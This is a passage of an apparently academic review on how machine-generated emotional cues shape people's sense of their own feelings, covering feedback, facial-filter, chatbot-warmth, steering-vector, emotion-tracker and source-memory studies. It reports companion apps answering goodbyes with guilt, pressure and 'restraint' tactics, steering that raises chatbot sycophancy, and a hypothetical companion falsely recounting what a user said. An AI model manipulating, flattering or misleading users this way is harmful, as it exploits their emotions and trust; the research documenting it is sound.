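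*Don't blame yourself* (Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having 60 people hold a vowel for four seconds at a time. During each attempt, the equipment briefly shifted the pitch they heard by either a quarter of a semitone or a whole one. After 100 attempts, an interviewer asked what they had noticed. All had noticed changes, but half thought their own voices had wavered. The interviewer then told everyone that the equipment had caused the changes, and the participants made another 100 attempts.

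People who had blamed themselves compensated less after learning the truth (p < .001). Compensation fell less, and not significantly, among those who had already suspected the equipment. If compensation were a sign that people had detected an outside source, it should have grown when they learned about the equipment. But the two groups' drops did not differ significantly (p = .088), so everyone may have compensated less with practice.

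The interviews are more useful than the pitch measurements for interpreting Goupil and colleagues' experiment. They show that many people notice a change in their voice without attributing it to a machine. Most or all of those who did suspect the equipment said it still sometimes felt as if they had made the change themselves, which means they had a feeling of agency without judging that they were responsible.

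The two interpretations of compensation may be compatible. Speakers who hear their voice come back too high could accept it as their own and treat the higher pitch as a slip. They would then correct the slip without concluding anything about their mood. That would explain why the happy voice had no significant effect on people who compensated, even if they didn't sense that the change came from outside. Nobody seems to have tested this.

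Franken and colleagues' "alien voice" experiments tested how strange a voice could become before people stopped correcting it. In one, 36 people held a vowel while hearing their voice raised by five semitones, enough to raise a 200-hertz voice to about 267 hertz. They still compensated when the equipment added brief further shifts, although the comparator model implies that a mismatch as large as five semitones should weaken the sense of agency and therefore the corrections. They may have treated the altered voice as their own because it began and ended when they did and followed their articulation.

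In *Drifting pitch awareness after exposure to altered auditory feedback*, Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues found that people's awareness of their own pitch drifted in one direction after they had listened to a raised version of their voice for some time, and in the opposite direction after a lowered version. People seem to update their idea of how they normally sound, which could make a permanent alteration harder to notice than the frequent switches in Goupil and colleagues' experiment.

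### A stranger's voice and words nobody said

Some experimenters have replaced the speaker's voice altogether. Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, looked for a vocal version of the rubber hand illusion. In that illusion, people come to feel that a visible rubber hand is theirs when someone strokes it in time with their own hidden hand. In the study, women said "day" or "too" into a microphone while hearing a recording of another woman saying the same word.

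On a scale from 1 to 7, the women generally disagreed that the voice felt like their own, but agreed that it felt like a modified version of their own. Difficulty telling the voices apart doesn't explain this, because ten people in a pilot version distinguished recordings of themselves from recordings of the stranger without error. The impression depended on the words matching. After five attempts in which the women said "day" or "too" but heard "page" or "test", their agreement that it was a modified version of their voice fell well below neutral. It partly recovered after more attempts with matching words.

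Calling this an illusion may be too strong. A woman who speaks into laboratory equipment and immediately hears the same word in a different voice might reasonably, but wrongly, infer that the equipment has modified her voice.

The stranger's voice also affected the women's own pitch. More of them moved towards hers than away from it, and the shift continued after the mismatched words had broken the illusion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the brain may use what it hears differently for controlling the voice and for recognising it. If so, a change in pitch in either direction is poor evidence of whose voice people think they are hearing.

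People may not need to speak to feel agency over a voice. *Self-ownership, not self-production, modulates bias and agency over a synthesised voice* (2024) reports that using a new synthetic voice in a social interaction did not increase people's sense of agency over it, and suggests that owning the voice may be enough to produce that sense. This is relevant to products that give users a synthetic voice of their own to speak through, but users normally think of a companion's voice as belonging to the companion.

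Most of these experiments changed how people's voices sounded, but Andreas Lind and colleagues changed the words people heard themselves say. In a 2014 study that Franken and colleagues summarise, participants did a Stroop task, in which they name the colour a word appears in while ignoring the colour it spells. On some trials, when participants gave the right answer, their headphones played a recording of their own voice giving the wrong one. They accepted some of these wrong answers as what they had just said.

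This experiment comes closer to showing that people adopt a label than the ones with happy and sad voices do, because the false signal had a definite meaning. If people sometimes learn what they have said by listening to themselves, a machine that changed "I'm tired" to "I'm sad" in their own voice might change what they think they told someone. But the inserted word had to arrive in their own voice as they spoke, and mistaking which colour they named is weak evidence about whether people would accept a false report of grief.

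Johansson and Hall had earlier shown that people can also accept a choice they didn't make. In their 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

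In choice blindness, people accepted a false record of their decision, rather than a false bodily signal, and then found reasons for it, much as Valins's participants seem to have done with the photographs. An AI companion could produce a similar error by falsely telling a user that they said last week that they preferred its company to their friends'. However, the experiment used strangers' faces, and people had little reason to remember which one they preferred. They would probably be harder to mislead about a friend.

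### Smiling on purpose

The voice experiments drew on the same idea as Laird's work on smiles and frowns. The best-known test of that idea was in 1988, when Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which pulls the mouth into something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth found the cartoons funnier. In 2016, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories had repeated the experiment and found almost no difference.

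Goupil and colleagues suggest that the effect is fragile because people often realise that the smile is artificial. They cite a 2018 experiment by Tom Noah, Yaacov Schul and Ruth Mayo in which the effect depended on whether a camera was recording the participants. This explanation suits their theory because it turns the failures into further evidence that self-attribution matters. But a camera may make people self-conscious, or lead them to rely less on their feelings when judging a joke, without making them more suspicious of the pen.

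In 2022, Nicholas Coles and colleagues reported different results from a larger test of facial feedback, with 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants who copied smiling faces in photographs, or moved their facial muscles into a smile on instruction, felt somewhat happier. The results for holding a pen in the mouth were inconclusive.

People who copy a smile from a photograph know why they are smiling, but the smile still seems to affect their feelings. This suggests that a signal can influence people's feelings even when they know someone else prompted it, as long as they produce it themselves. In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, however, software, rather than the speaker, produced the emotional tone.

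That difference matters for AI companions, which rarely play back a user's own voice but constantly invite users to express affection. A user who answers "I love you too" has actually said it, without software altering how it sounded. If expressing a feeling can strengthen it even when people know what prompted them, telling users that the companion's declaration was scripted may do little to reduce the effect of their own reply.

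## Experiments in which the emotional cue comes from someone else

An AI companion's "I'll miss you" is more like a smile on someone else's face than a faked heartbeat or an altered recording of one's own voice. Nobody mistakes a date's smile for their own, but they may feel attracted to the person and be wrong about why. Experiments with other people's expressions are therefore the closer parallel to a companion. They bear on whether people misjudge what caused a feeling, rather than whether they mistake someone else's emotional cue for their own.

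Emotional contagion is the spread of an emotion from one party to another through its expression. Someone cheered up by a friend really is more cheerful, and is mistaken only if they attribute the change to something else, such as wine they drank.

### Smiles altered by software

*Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) reports a speed-dating experiment over video. Software tracked each person's face and reshaped it in real time, so that the person seemed to smile slightly more or less than they did. The 31 participants were single, heterosexual and 22 years old on average. Most had four unscripted dates of four minutes each. The software increased both people's smiles on one date, reduced both on another, and increased one while reducing the other on the remaining two. People saw their partner's altered face but never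 their own.

Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of their partner and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they expected to want to see them again. They repeated the rating after the date, and the researchers analysed the change. Attraction was highest when the software had raised both smiles, and the difference from the mixed dates was medium (d > 0.55). Participants also thought their partner liked them more when the software had raised the partner's smile.

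Arias-Sarah and colleagues found no sign that anyone had noticed the altered smiles, even when they described the software afterwards and asked participants whether they thought it had been used on their own dates. Altering a partner's smile also had no reliable effect on participants' ratings of how much that partner had smiled (p = .14). If people responded to a difference in smiling that they couldn't report, they could hardly have allowed for it when explaining their attraction. But with so few participants, a non-significant result doesn't show that they saw no difference.

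The small sample is also a problem for the main result. The researchers had calculated that 33 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in a simple comparison. With 60 dates spread over four conditions, the result for two raised smiles depends on about 15 dates, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. However, the researchers had predicted that attraction would be highest when both smiles were raised, and the statistical evidence for the combined effect was fairly strong (p = .001).

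Altering someone's smile could affect their own attraction even though only their partner saw the change, presumably because the partner behaved differently towards them. Men's voices did change when the software raised a woman's smile. So a man who said after a good date that the woman had been lovely to talk to might be partly right, since his altered smile may have made her friendlier to him.

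The results don't fit a simple account in which people become happier by copying a smile they see. The researchers found no evidence that participants imitated the altered smiles. People also rated conversations more highly when the software reduced both smiles than when it increased one and reduced the other, so it seems to have mattered whether the smiles matched, as well as how friendly they looked.

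At the end, the researchers told everyone about the software and explained that it could have caused anything uncomfortable on the dates. Asking for ratings again at that point would have tested whether attraction fades once people learn of an outside cause. The University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) compares the software to the filters on Instagram and TikTok. A company that animates a companion's face would not need a filter, because it already decides how much the face smiles.

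*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of same-sex strangers played Twenty Questions and then got to know each other through cartoonish avatars that copied their facial movements. For some pairs, the software multiplied the strength of each smile by 1.5. People in those pairs rated their positive feelings at an average of 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.57 for people whose avatars smiled accurately. They did not like their partners significantly more (p = .06), and they did not choose to spend longer on the avatar system before switching to a face-to-face conversation.

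These participants noticed the smiling. Their agreement that their partner's avatar had smiled averaged 6.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.24 in the group with accurate smiles. Most didn't know that software had exaggerated the smiles. If they attributed their good mood to a partner who smiled a lot, they had identified the right cue but were partly wrong about its source. Companion users could similarly be wrong about the source of affectionate wording.

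In a third group, the avatars wore a fixed, slight smile and could only open and close their mouths, yet people felt about as positive (2.62) as those who saw accurate smiles. This complicates the avatar result, because it isn't clear why exaggerated smiles would improve people's moods if ordinary ones made no detectable difference. The researchers also excluded four people, all from the exaggerated-smile group, who had suspected an alteration or remarked that the avatar looked happy. With 145 people in the analysis, this probably made little difference, but it removed some of those most aware of the cue.

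### Moods that spread through text

The best-known experiment on emotional contagion through text took place on Facebook. In 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported that the company had hidden some emotional posts from the news feeds of about 689,000 users for one week. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The share of negative words rose by even less. The largest effect was d = 0.02, which was statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

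*Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a paper on social media and resilience, cites this experiment as highlighting "the powerful influence of curated content". A change of one word in a thousand is not a powerful influence, at least for the average user. The effect could have been larger for a few people, but the experiment can't show that it was. It also counted words rather than measuring feelings, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

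The posts that users saw were genuine. Users who felt slightly flat after reading them could have been right that their friends' news was the reason, even though the company had concealed why they were seeing that news instead of something happier. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that such experiments manipulate what people see on a massive scale, with unknown consequences for them, and observed Twitter users instead.

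Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to study contagion without altering anyone's feed. Rain in one city affected the emotional content of Facebook posts there and of posts by friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Because moods don't affect rainfall, this is better evidence of influence than a correlation between friends' moods, which could arise because friends are often alike. A person in the dry city would be unlikely to attribute their mood to a friend's weather, though this study too measured posts rather than feelings.

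*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who discussed emotional topics with a GPT-4 chatbot and 193 who wrote about the same topics in a journal. The 12 topics ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression. Participants rated their own happiness from 0 to 100. Ratings were higher after chatting than after journaling for nine topics, and the gap was widest for unpleasant topics.

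The paper does not describe any random assignment to the two groups. The chatbot users were 45 years old on average and 43% were women, while the journal writers averaged 37 and 62% were women. The difference in happiness remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and depression. The chatbot users' first messages were similar to the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the groups started out alike. But people spent about five minutes on each conversation and about one on each journal entry, so someone who wrote about a humiliation in a journal had less time to recover before rating their happiness.

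Heffner and colleagues also examined how emotional tone passed back and forth. They had GPT-4 rate each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot tended to match the user's tone, as companion apps do in logs of real conversations, but was usually more positive. On unpleasant topics, users' messages became more positive as the conversation went on. The researchers then predicted the tone of each user message from the messages before it:

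$$U_t = a + 0.21\,U_{t-1} + 0.35\,C_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here U is the user's tone, C is the chatbot's, t is the position in the conversation, a is a constant and e is the error term. The coefficient in the other direction, from the user's earlier tone to the chatbot's later tone, was also 0.35. Heffner and colleagues interpret this as mutual influence, in which people gradually adopt the chatbot's positive tone.

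The user's tone almost certainly affects the chatbot's, because the model generates its replies from the user's words. The evidence that the chatbot's tone affects the user's is much weaker, even though the chatbot's message came first. Ratings measure mood imperfectly, and the chatbot's reply may reflect part of the user's mood that the rating missed.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user's mood stays the same throughout a conversation, and moods vary between users with a variance of 1. The rating of each message equals the user's mood plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. The chatbot's tone simply reflects the user's mood, with a separate error of the same size. If every score is measured from its average, the best linear prediction of the user's next rating is:

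$$\hat{U}_t = \frac{U_{t-1} + C_{t-1}}{3}$$

The chatbot's tone gets a coefficient of 0.33, close to the one Heffner and colleagues found, although the chatbot has no effect on the user in this example. The user and the chatbot might also both become more positive simply because conversations about problems tend to move from what went wrong to what might help.

Another of their findings has a similar problem. Users were happier when their later messages were more positive than their first one, which the researchers attribute to an emotional tone that exceeded expectations. But they inferred each user's expectations from the tone of the first message instead of asking. Self-perception theory fits equally well, since users might infer that they feel better from their own increasingly hopeful words. Or they might just feel better and therefore write more positively.

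### Changing how warm a chatbot is

Randomly varying the chatbot's manner avoids the main problem with lagged correlations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

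The two voice conditions used the same pair of synthetic speakers, but instructed the model to be professional in the neutral condition and more responsive and expressive in the engaging one. Automated analysis rated the engaging voice as happier, and people spent slightly longer with it, averaging 6.16 minutes a day compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. They told the engaging voice more about their lives and thoughts than they told the neutral one, but expressed their feelings about equally to both.

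After four weeks, controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people in both voice groups were very slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. The differences were 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point dependence scale. The benefits faded with heavier use. Among the heaviest users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more compulsive use than those who used text.

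Adjusting for time spent makes these results harder to interpret, because the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who spends ten minutes a day with a flat, professional voice may already have been more in need of company than someone who spends ten minutes with a lively one. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better than none.

The trial also did not isolate the effect of vocal emotion, because the instructions changed the model's words as well as its tone. Automated classifiers found empathy in 43% of the engaging voice's messages, 29% of the neutral voice's and 47% of the text replies. Fang and colleagues recommend separating voice quality from content in future studies. Participants rated their emotional state before and after each day's session, but the main analysis used the weekly measures of loneliness, socialising, dependence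 and compulsive use, so it shows little about whether a cheerful voice improved anyone's mood that day.

Researchers could easily mistake feelings that users bring to a voice chat for an effect of the voice. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations and found that most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. They found no clear evidence of this difference in the trial, where researchers decided who used voice. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. They also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so a trial that reports averages could miss a strong effect on a few people.

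Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had finer control over the chatbot's manner because they altered the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of reply:

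$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

In this equation, h stands for the original activations at one stage of processing, v for the steering vector, and λ for the strength and direction of steering. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector to make the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, expressing emotion and showing personal interest. The model was warmer with λ at 0.5 or 1, colder and more formal at −0.5 or −1, and unchanged at 0. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs with λ at 0.28.

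They recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of the five settings. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about personal matters and half about government policy. Those who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. Allowing for their mood beforehand, people felt better after talking to the warmer versions than to the colder ones, by about 2.5% of the scale. This benefit declined over the month, and the warmer versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

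Compared with a lagged correlation, this is better evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect its user's mood, though the effect was small. It doesn't show that people caught the model's warmth. Steering also made the model more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree). The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% to 89% between λ = −1.5 and λ = 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Some participants may have felt better because the model agreed with them. The comparison was with colder versions, so the difference could also partly reflect people's dislike of a cold reply.

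The trial gives some support to the prediction that people resist cues that clash with the situation. The model was most appealing, and produced the most attachment, when it was moderately warm (λ = 0.5), and people liked it less at full strength. But they may have found it overbearing without suspecting that it was trying to influence them.

People who had the warmer versions were also sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. Over the month, they found those versions less engaging but grew sadder about stopping. A participant who took that sadness as proof of growing fondness would be contradicting their own engagement ratings. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both access to the model and a paid daily routine. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down, and 44% chose to spend extra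 time saying goodbye. People with the warmer versions were not reliably more likely to do so than people with the colder ones.

One result comes close to showing a mistake about causes. Half of the participants used a model that remembered earlier conversations, and half used one that didn't. Among those whose model had no memory, the warmer versions still seemed more personalised, by 13 points out of 100. People apparently took friendliness as a sign that the model knew them. This was an error about the model, not about their own feelings, but a user who believes the model remembers them can explain their attachment that way and overlook how the company designed it.

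### What the researchers asked

None of these studies reports a direct question about what people thought had caused their feelings. Some included questions that came close.

| Study | How researchers measured the response | Closest question to one about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Video dates with altered smiles | Ratings of attraction | Whether the video set-up had affected their impression of each other, and whether software had altered their partner's smile |
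| Conversations through avatars | Mood questionnaire | What they thought the study was about |
| Facebook news feeds | Words in users' posts | None |
| Chatbot conversations and journals | Happiness ratings | What they thought of the chatbot |
| ChatGPT by text or voice | Mood, loneliness and dependence ratings | Whether they shared the chatbot's emotions |
| Survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users | Agreement with statements | Whether ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations |
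| Warmer and colder models | Mood and attachment ratings | Whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over |

The question about the video set-up is the most useful of these, but the researchers introduced it by mentioning poor picture and sound, which gave participants little reason to think about smiles. In the steering trial, participants also wrote a short reflection at the end, and some may have given their own explanations there.

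The trial's question about sadness has a different problem, because it includes an explanation for the feeling. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Someone who felt a bit low on a Friday afternoon for no obvious reason could agree, taking both the label "sad" and the cause from the questionnaire.

A better test would randomly vary a chatbot's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then ask people how much of their mood they attribute to their day, the topic, the chatbot's manner and how the company designed it. If the warmer version improved its users' moods but they gave its manner no more credit than users of the colder version did, they would have overlooked a real cause. Researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants these questions, because asking about a possible cause can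 change how people interpret their feelings.

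## Studies of machines that name a user's feelings or write in the user's voice

A companion that tells a user "you sound sad" gives an emotional cue and also names the user's feeling. Other systems that do this can seem more authoritative because they display readings from the user's body or write as if they were the user. Their output is closer to the signals people use to judge their own feelings than a date's smile or a chatbot's warm tone is, so if the first prediction is right, these systems should mislead people more easily.

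### Readings from the skin

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) began with a survey of 188 people. Respondents were very interested in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many expected it to measure their emotional experiences objectively. According to Hollis's 2018 dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, respondents chose up to three things they would like technology to track and gave their main reason for each. Of those who chose emotion, 63.3% mainly wanted to understand themselves better or to see how their emotions related to other things, while people who chose calories mostly wanted to reach a goal or improve. One respondent wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions," and a person who wants an emotion tracker for that reason would have trouble checking its readings.

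In the experiment that followed, Hollis and colleagues measured the skin conductance of 64 participants and presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced the emotions people reported. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) reports that the negative version increased stress and the positive one reduced it. Participants deferred to the system even though they described ways they had tested it. Some overruled their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

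Neither label was plainly false, since any kind of arousal raises skin conductance. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept a machine's label for their feelings when their physical arousal is ambiguous, but not that they would accept a label that contradicted a clear feeling.

Hearing that a sensor has detected stress is also stressful. Hollis's dissertation cites an earlier study in which people who saw an automatic display of their stress rated themselves as more stressed than people who saw no display. If a label produces the feeling it names, the label becomes accurate, and any mistake the person makes is likely to be about the cause. For example, they may blame their workload for stress that partly came from the display.

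The dissertation also reports a later experiment, in which people took a maths test while a wristband vibrated. Hollis told all of them that the vibrations indicated stress, but varied the system's stated goal. Some read that it would help them reduce stress, others that it would give them accurate self-knowledge, and a control group read nothing about a goal. Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment could not retest the 2018 result, because everybody received the same label.

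### A mood meter that moved at random

A companion usually infers feelings from what a user types. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) built a web page that appeared to do this. Twelve people wrote about three recent events that had affected them while a gauge moved between negative and positive. They believed an algorithm was assessing their writing, but the gauge moved at random each time they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight bias in one direction. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

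Several people tested the gauge and still believed in it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times, and decided that it recognised both as good words. Another excused a poor reading with "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as though the gauge could detect the real mood behind their words. One of them had a hard week but listed mostly minor problems, and thought that "strictly from the writing" the reading should have been closer to neutral.

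This was a small pilot, and the researchers kept changing the page while the first four people tried it. The gauge drifted either up or down, so by luck it would have ended on the correct side about half the time for anyone whose writing was mostly cheerful or mostly gloomy. Rating the gauge as accurate also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about how they felt. The person with the hard week already knew it had been hard, and was wrong only about what the gauge could detect.

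Even so, the excuses suggest how a companion could come to seem insightful. If it tells a joking user that they seem low underneath, one who is low will be impressed, and one who isn't may assume they gave it the wrong impression. Explaining how such a system works doesn't reliably make people more sceptical. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a working emotion detector and found that explanations made some people think it more accurate and others less.

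### When people believe the device

People who live with a device are often harder to persuade. Dritsa and Houben interviewed smartwatch users about readings that contradicted their experience. Fourteen, including one who said "The watch is not gonna tell me that I slept well," said they ignored such readings because they trusted their own feelings.

A few users did trust the device's reading over their own feelings. One person was satisfied with their night until they saw a poor sleep score, and then "felt like I didn't sleep that good". The same person once felt stressed, saw a normal heart rate and calmed down. Another user came to trust the watch because it had so often matched their impression of their sleep. When the two disagreed, the user concluded, "Maybe I'm not aware."

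Trusting a watch about one's sleep is reasonable, because people can't observe themselves while they are unconscious and a watch can at least detect movement. An AI companion has no comparable access to a user's feelings. But it may have a record of months of conversation that the user has largely forgotten, and a user who has found it perceptive about one thing may trust it about another.

How sure people are of their own feelings also affects whether they accept a machine's description of those feelings. Four of the smartwatch users had slept badly but received a good score. They were sure how they felt, and the score annoyed them instead of persuading them. Hollis's dissertation describes research in which people whose attention was overloaded relied on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt moments earlier. Apparently, people with little evidence about their own feelings will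 rely on some other description, even when no machine offers one.

Expectations can also lead people to accept a label, as they did for those who made excuses for the random gauge. The dissertation reports that users of self-tracking systems tend to doubt unflattering analyses. People probably resist flattering descriptions less, but unflattering ones can still influence them, as the "stressed" label and the poor sleep score both did to some extent.

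In the farewell example, a companion describes a user's faint guilt as sadness. All three conditions would favour that label if the user had often found the companion perceptive. They would not favour the label if the companion told someone grieving for a parent that they seemed relaxed.

A machine can also add its emotional label to a message the user sends. In *Speejis*, Aslan, Griggio and colleagues (2025) built a voice-messaging system that chooses emojis from the sound of the sender's voice and attaches them to the recording. All 12 people who tried it preferred it to plain voice messages. The study measured how they liked using it, so it doesn't show whether a sad face on a message the sender had thought neutral would make them wonder about their mood.

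### Thoughts rewritten in the first person

Some mental health tools go further and rewrite a person's thoughts. They automate cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which people learn to describe a problem in less damaging terms. "I'm a complete failure" might become "It was a setback". In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) report a 2024 test of such a tool with 28 people, nearly all graduate students. Each wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote the account in the first person, with instructions to keep the writer's style. Participants rated their feelings and the text before and after reading the new version, then edited it and discussed it in an interview.

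On a five-point scale, the 28 participants rated their sense of ownership an average of 1.93 points lower for the rewritten account than for their own, so the rewritten account's average was at most 3.07. Ownership fell for 22 of them. They also rated the rewritten account 1.29 points less true to their current selves, but 0.61 points closer to the people they wanted to be.

The interviews explain some of the drop. One participant said the tool seemed to be "putting words in my mouth", and another wanted to ask it, "Why are you trying to be me?" One complained that it had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of her story. Another corrected a passage about "five enjoyable hours" with someone, saying the model had misinterpreted what they wrote. Several said they would accept the same suggestions more easily from a voice that addressed them as "you".

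These reactions count against part of the first prediction, that people often take outside cues in drafted messages for their own. Most participants noticed that the text wasn't quite theirs, even though it was written in the first person and described their own lives. But this was easy to notice, because they knew an AI system had rewritten the account and they had finished their own version only minutes earlier. People might not notice small changes that a product made without telling them. Yang and colleagues also note that other researchers have played people reframed thoughts in a synthetic copy of their own voice, to help them absorb the message.

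Not everyone rejected the new text. One participant felt as if the suggestions were "really coming from me", and another had struggled to name feelings that ran together until the tool separated them. The person who complained about words in their mouth was also struck by how well the word "often" captured a feeling. The one who asked why the tool was trying to be her said it had given her the word "beneficial" for a past relationship she had not thought of that way. Both accepted the tool's description while resenting that it wrote in their voice, so people can evidently adopt a label without mistaking it for their own.

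Participants' negative feelings fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, while their positive feelings barely changed. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from writing about the problem and then taking a break from it. Yang and colleagues cite research in which AI-written reframings reduced negative emotions more than human-written ones, even when people knew they came from AI. This suggests that words can change how people feel even when people don't mistake those words for their own.

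### Remembering who wrote it

A week after a text is rewritten, people no longer have a fresh memory of the original to compare it with. According to the source-monitoring framework, memories don't come with a record of their origin, so people infer it from details such as what they saw, heard and felt, where and when it happened, and how much mental effort it took. Remembering a struggle for a word suggests that you wrote the sentence, while remembering a chat window suggests that you read it there. When such details are faint, people rely on how familiar the content seems or how easily it comes to mind. Text that someone produced with a chatbot is easy to confuse with their own because it concerns the same problem, reads smoothly and often ends up in the same document.

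Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Each produced 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. When the chatbot supplied the ideas, participants had to copy its words. About six days later, they saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI.

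| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Wrong about the idea | Wrong about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 62.3% | 21.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 20.7% | 10.8% |

These error rates are estimates from a statistical model. The last column may make participants look too accurate, because across all the sentences they identified the writer correctly only 72.8% of the time.

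When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly identified whose idea it was less than half the time. This was partly because the test showed the sentences but not the original ideas, so someone who recognised their own phrasing could easily conclude that the idea was theirs too. Participants' confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was not significantly higher when they were right.

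A correct answer could also be a lucky guess. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea with probability s = 0.39, and otherwise guessed "AI" with probability g = 0.43. For an idea that came from the chatbot, the chance of a correct answer is then:

$$P(\text{correct}) = s + (1 - s)g = 0.39 + 0.61 \times 0.43 \approx 0.65$$

So reporting only the 65% accuracy would hide that people remembered the source just 39% of the time. These figures are averages across all four ways of working, which differed a great deal. When people had forgotten who wrote a sentence, they guessed "AI" 60% of the time, so they were not simply claiming every sentence as their own.

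They also said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had tackled, even though each sentence contained a distinctive name. This makes it more plausible that users would accept a companion's false account of what they had told it, at least about a subject they had discussed with it.

People can make these mistakes without misreading their own feelings. A person might forget that an app drafted "I've felt distant from you lately" and still know that they had just been busy. To misread their feelings, they would also have to treat the sentence as evidence of how they had felt, and the sentence would have to be wrong. Self-perception theory makes it plausible that people would treat the sentence as evidence when the original feeling was vague. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this, and they chose problems that were unlikely to provoke emotion.

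Emotional content could make the source easier or harder to remember. In the framework, feelings are one clue to where a memory came from, so someone who cried while writing a letter will probably remember writing it. Someone who approved a tactful draft on the bus has far fewer clues. To test whether such drafts change how people remember their feelings, researchers could ask people to rate their sadness and then approve a message that slightly overstates it. A week later, those who had forgotten who wrote the message should remember more sadness than they originally reported, and more than those who remembered its source. If both groups' memories shifted equally, the message's wording would have changed them without any confusion about who wrote it.

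## Observations of companion apps and their users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers produced the emotional cues themselves. Companion apps produce such cues every day, and several research groups have recorded the apps' messages and asked long-term users what they think of them.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before they left. A goodbye signals that a session is about to end while the app can still prolong it.

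To see how apps respond, the researchers audited 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each of six apps. They sent these goodbyes themselves. After a chatbot had answered four messages, they wrote something like "I think I'll log off now" and kept the reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** (34% of manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the companion.
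- **Pressure to respond** (20%) uses questions to demand an answer.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%) hints at something the user will get by staying.
- **Restraint** (13%) suggests that the user can't go without the companion's permission, sometimes by describing a physical grip.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%) means carrying on as if the user hadn't said it.

These shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

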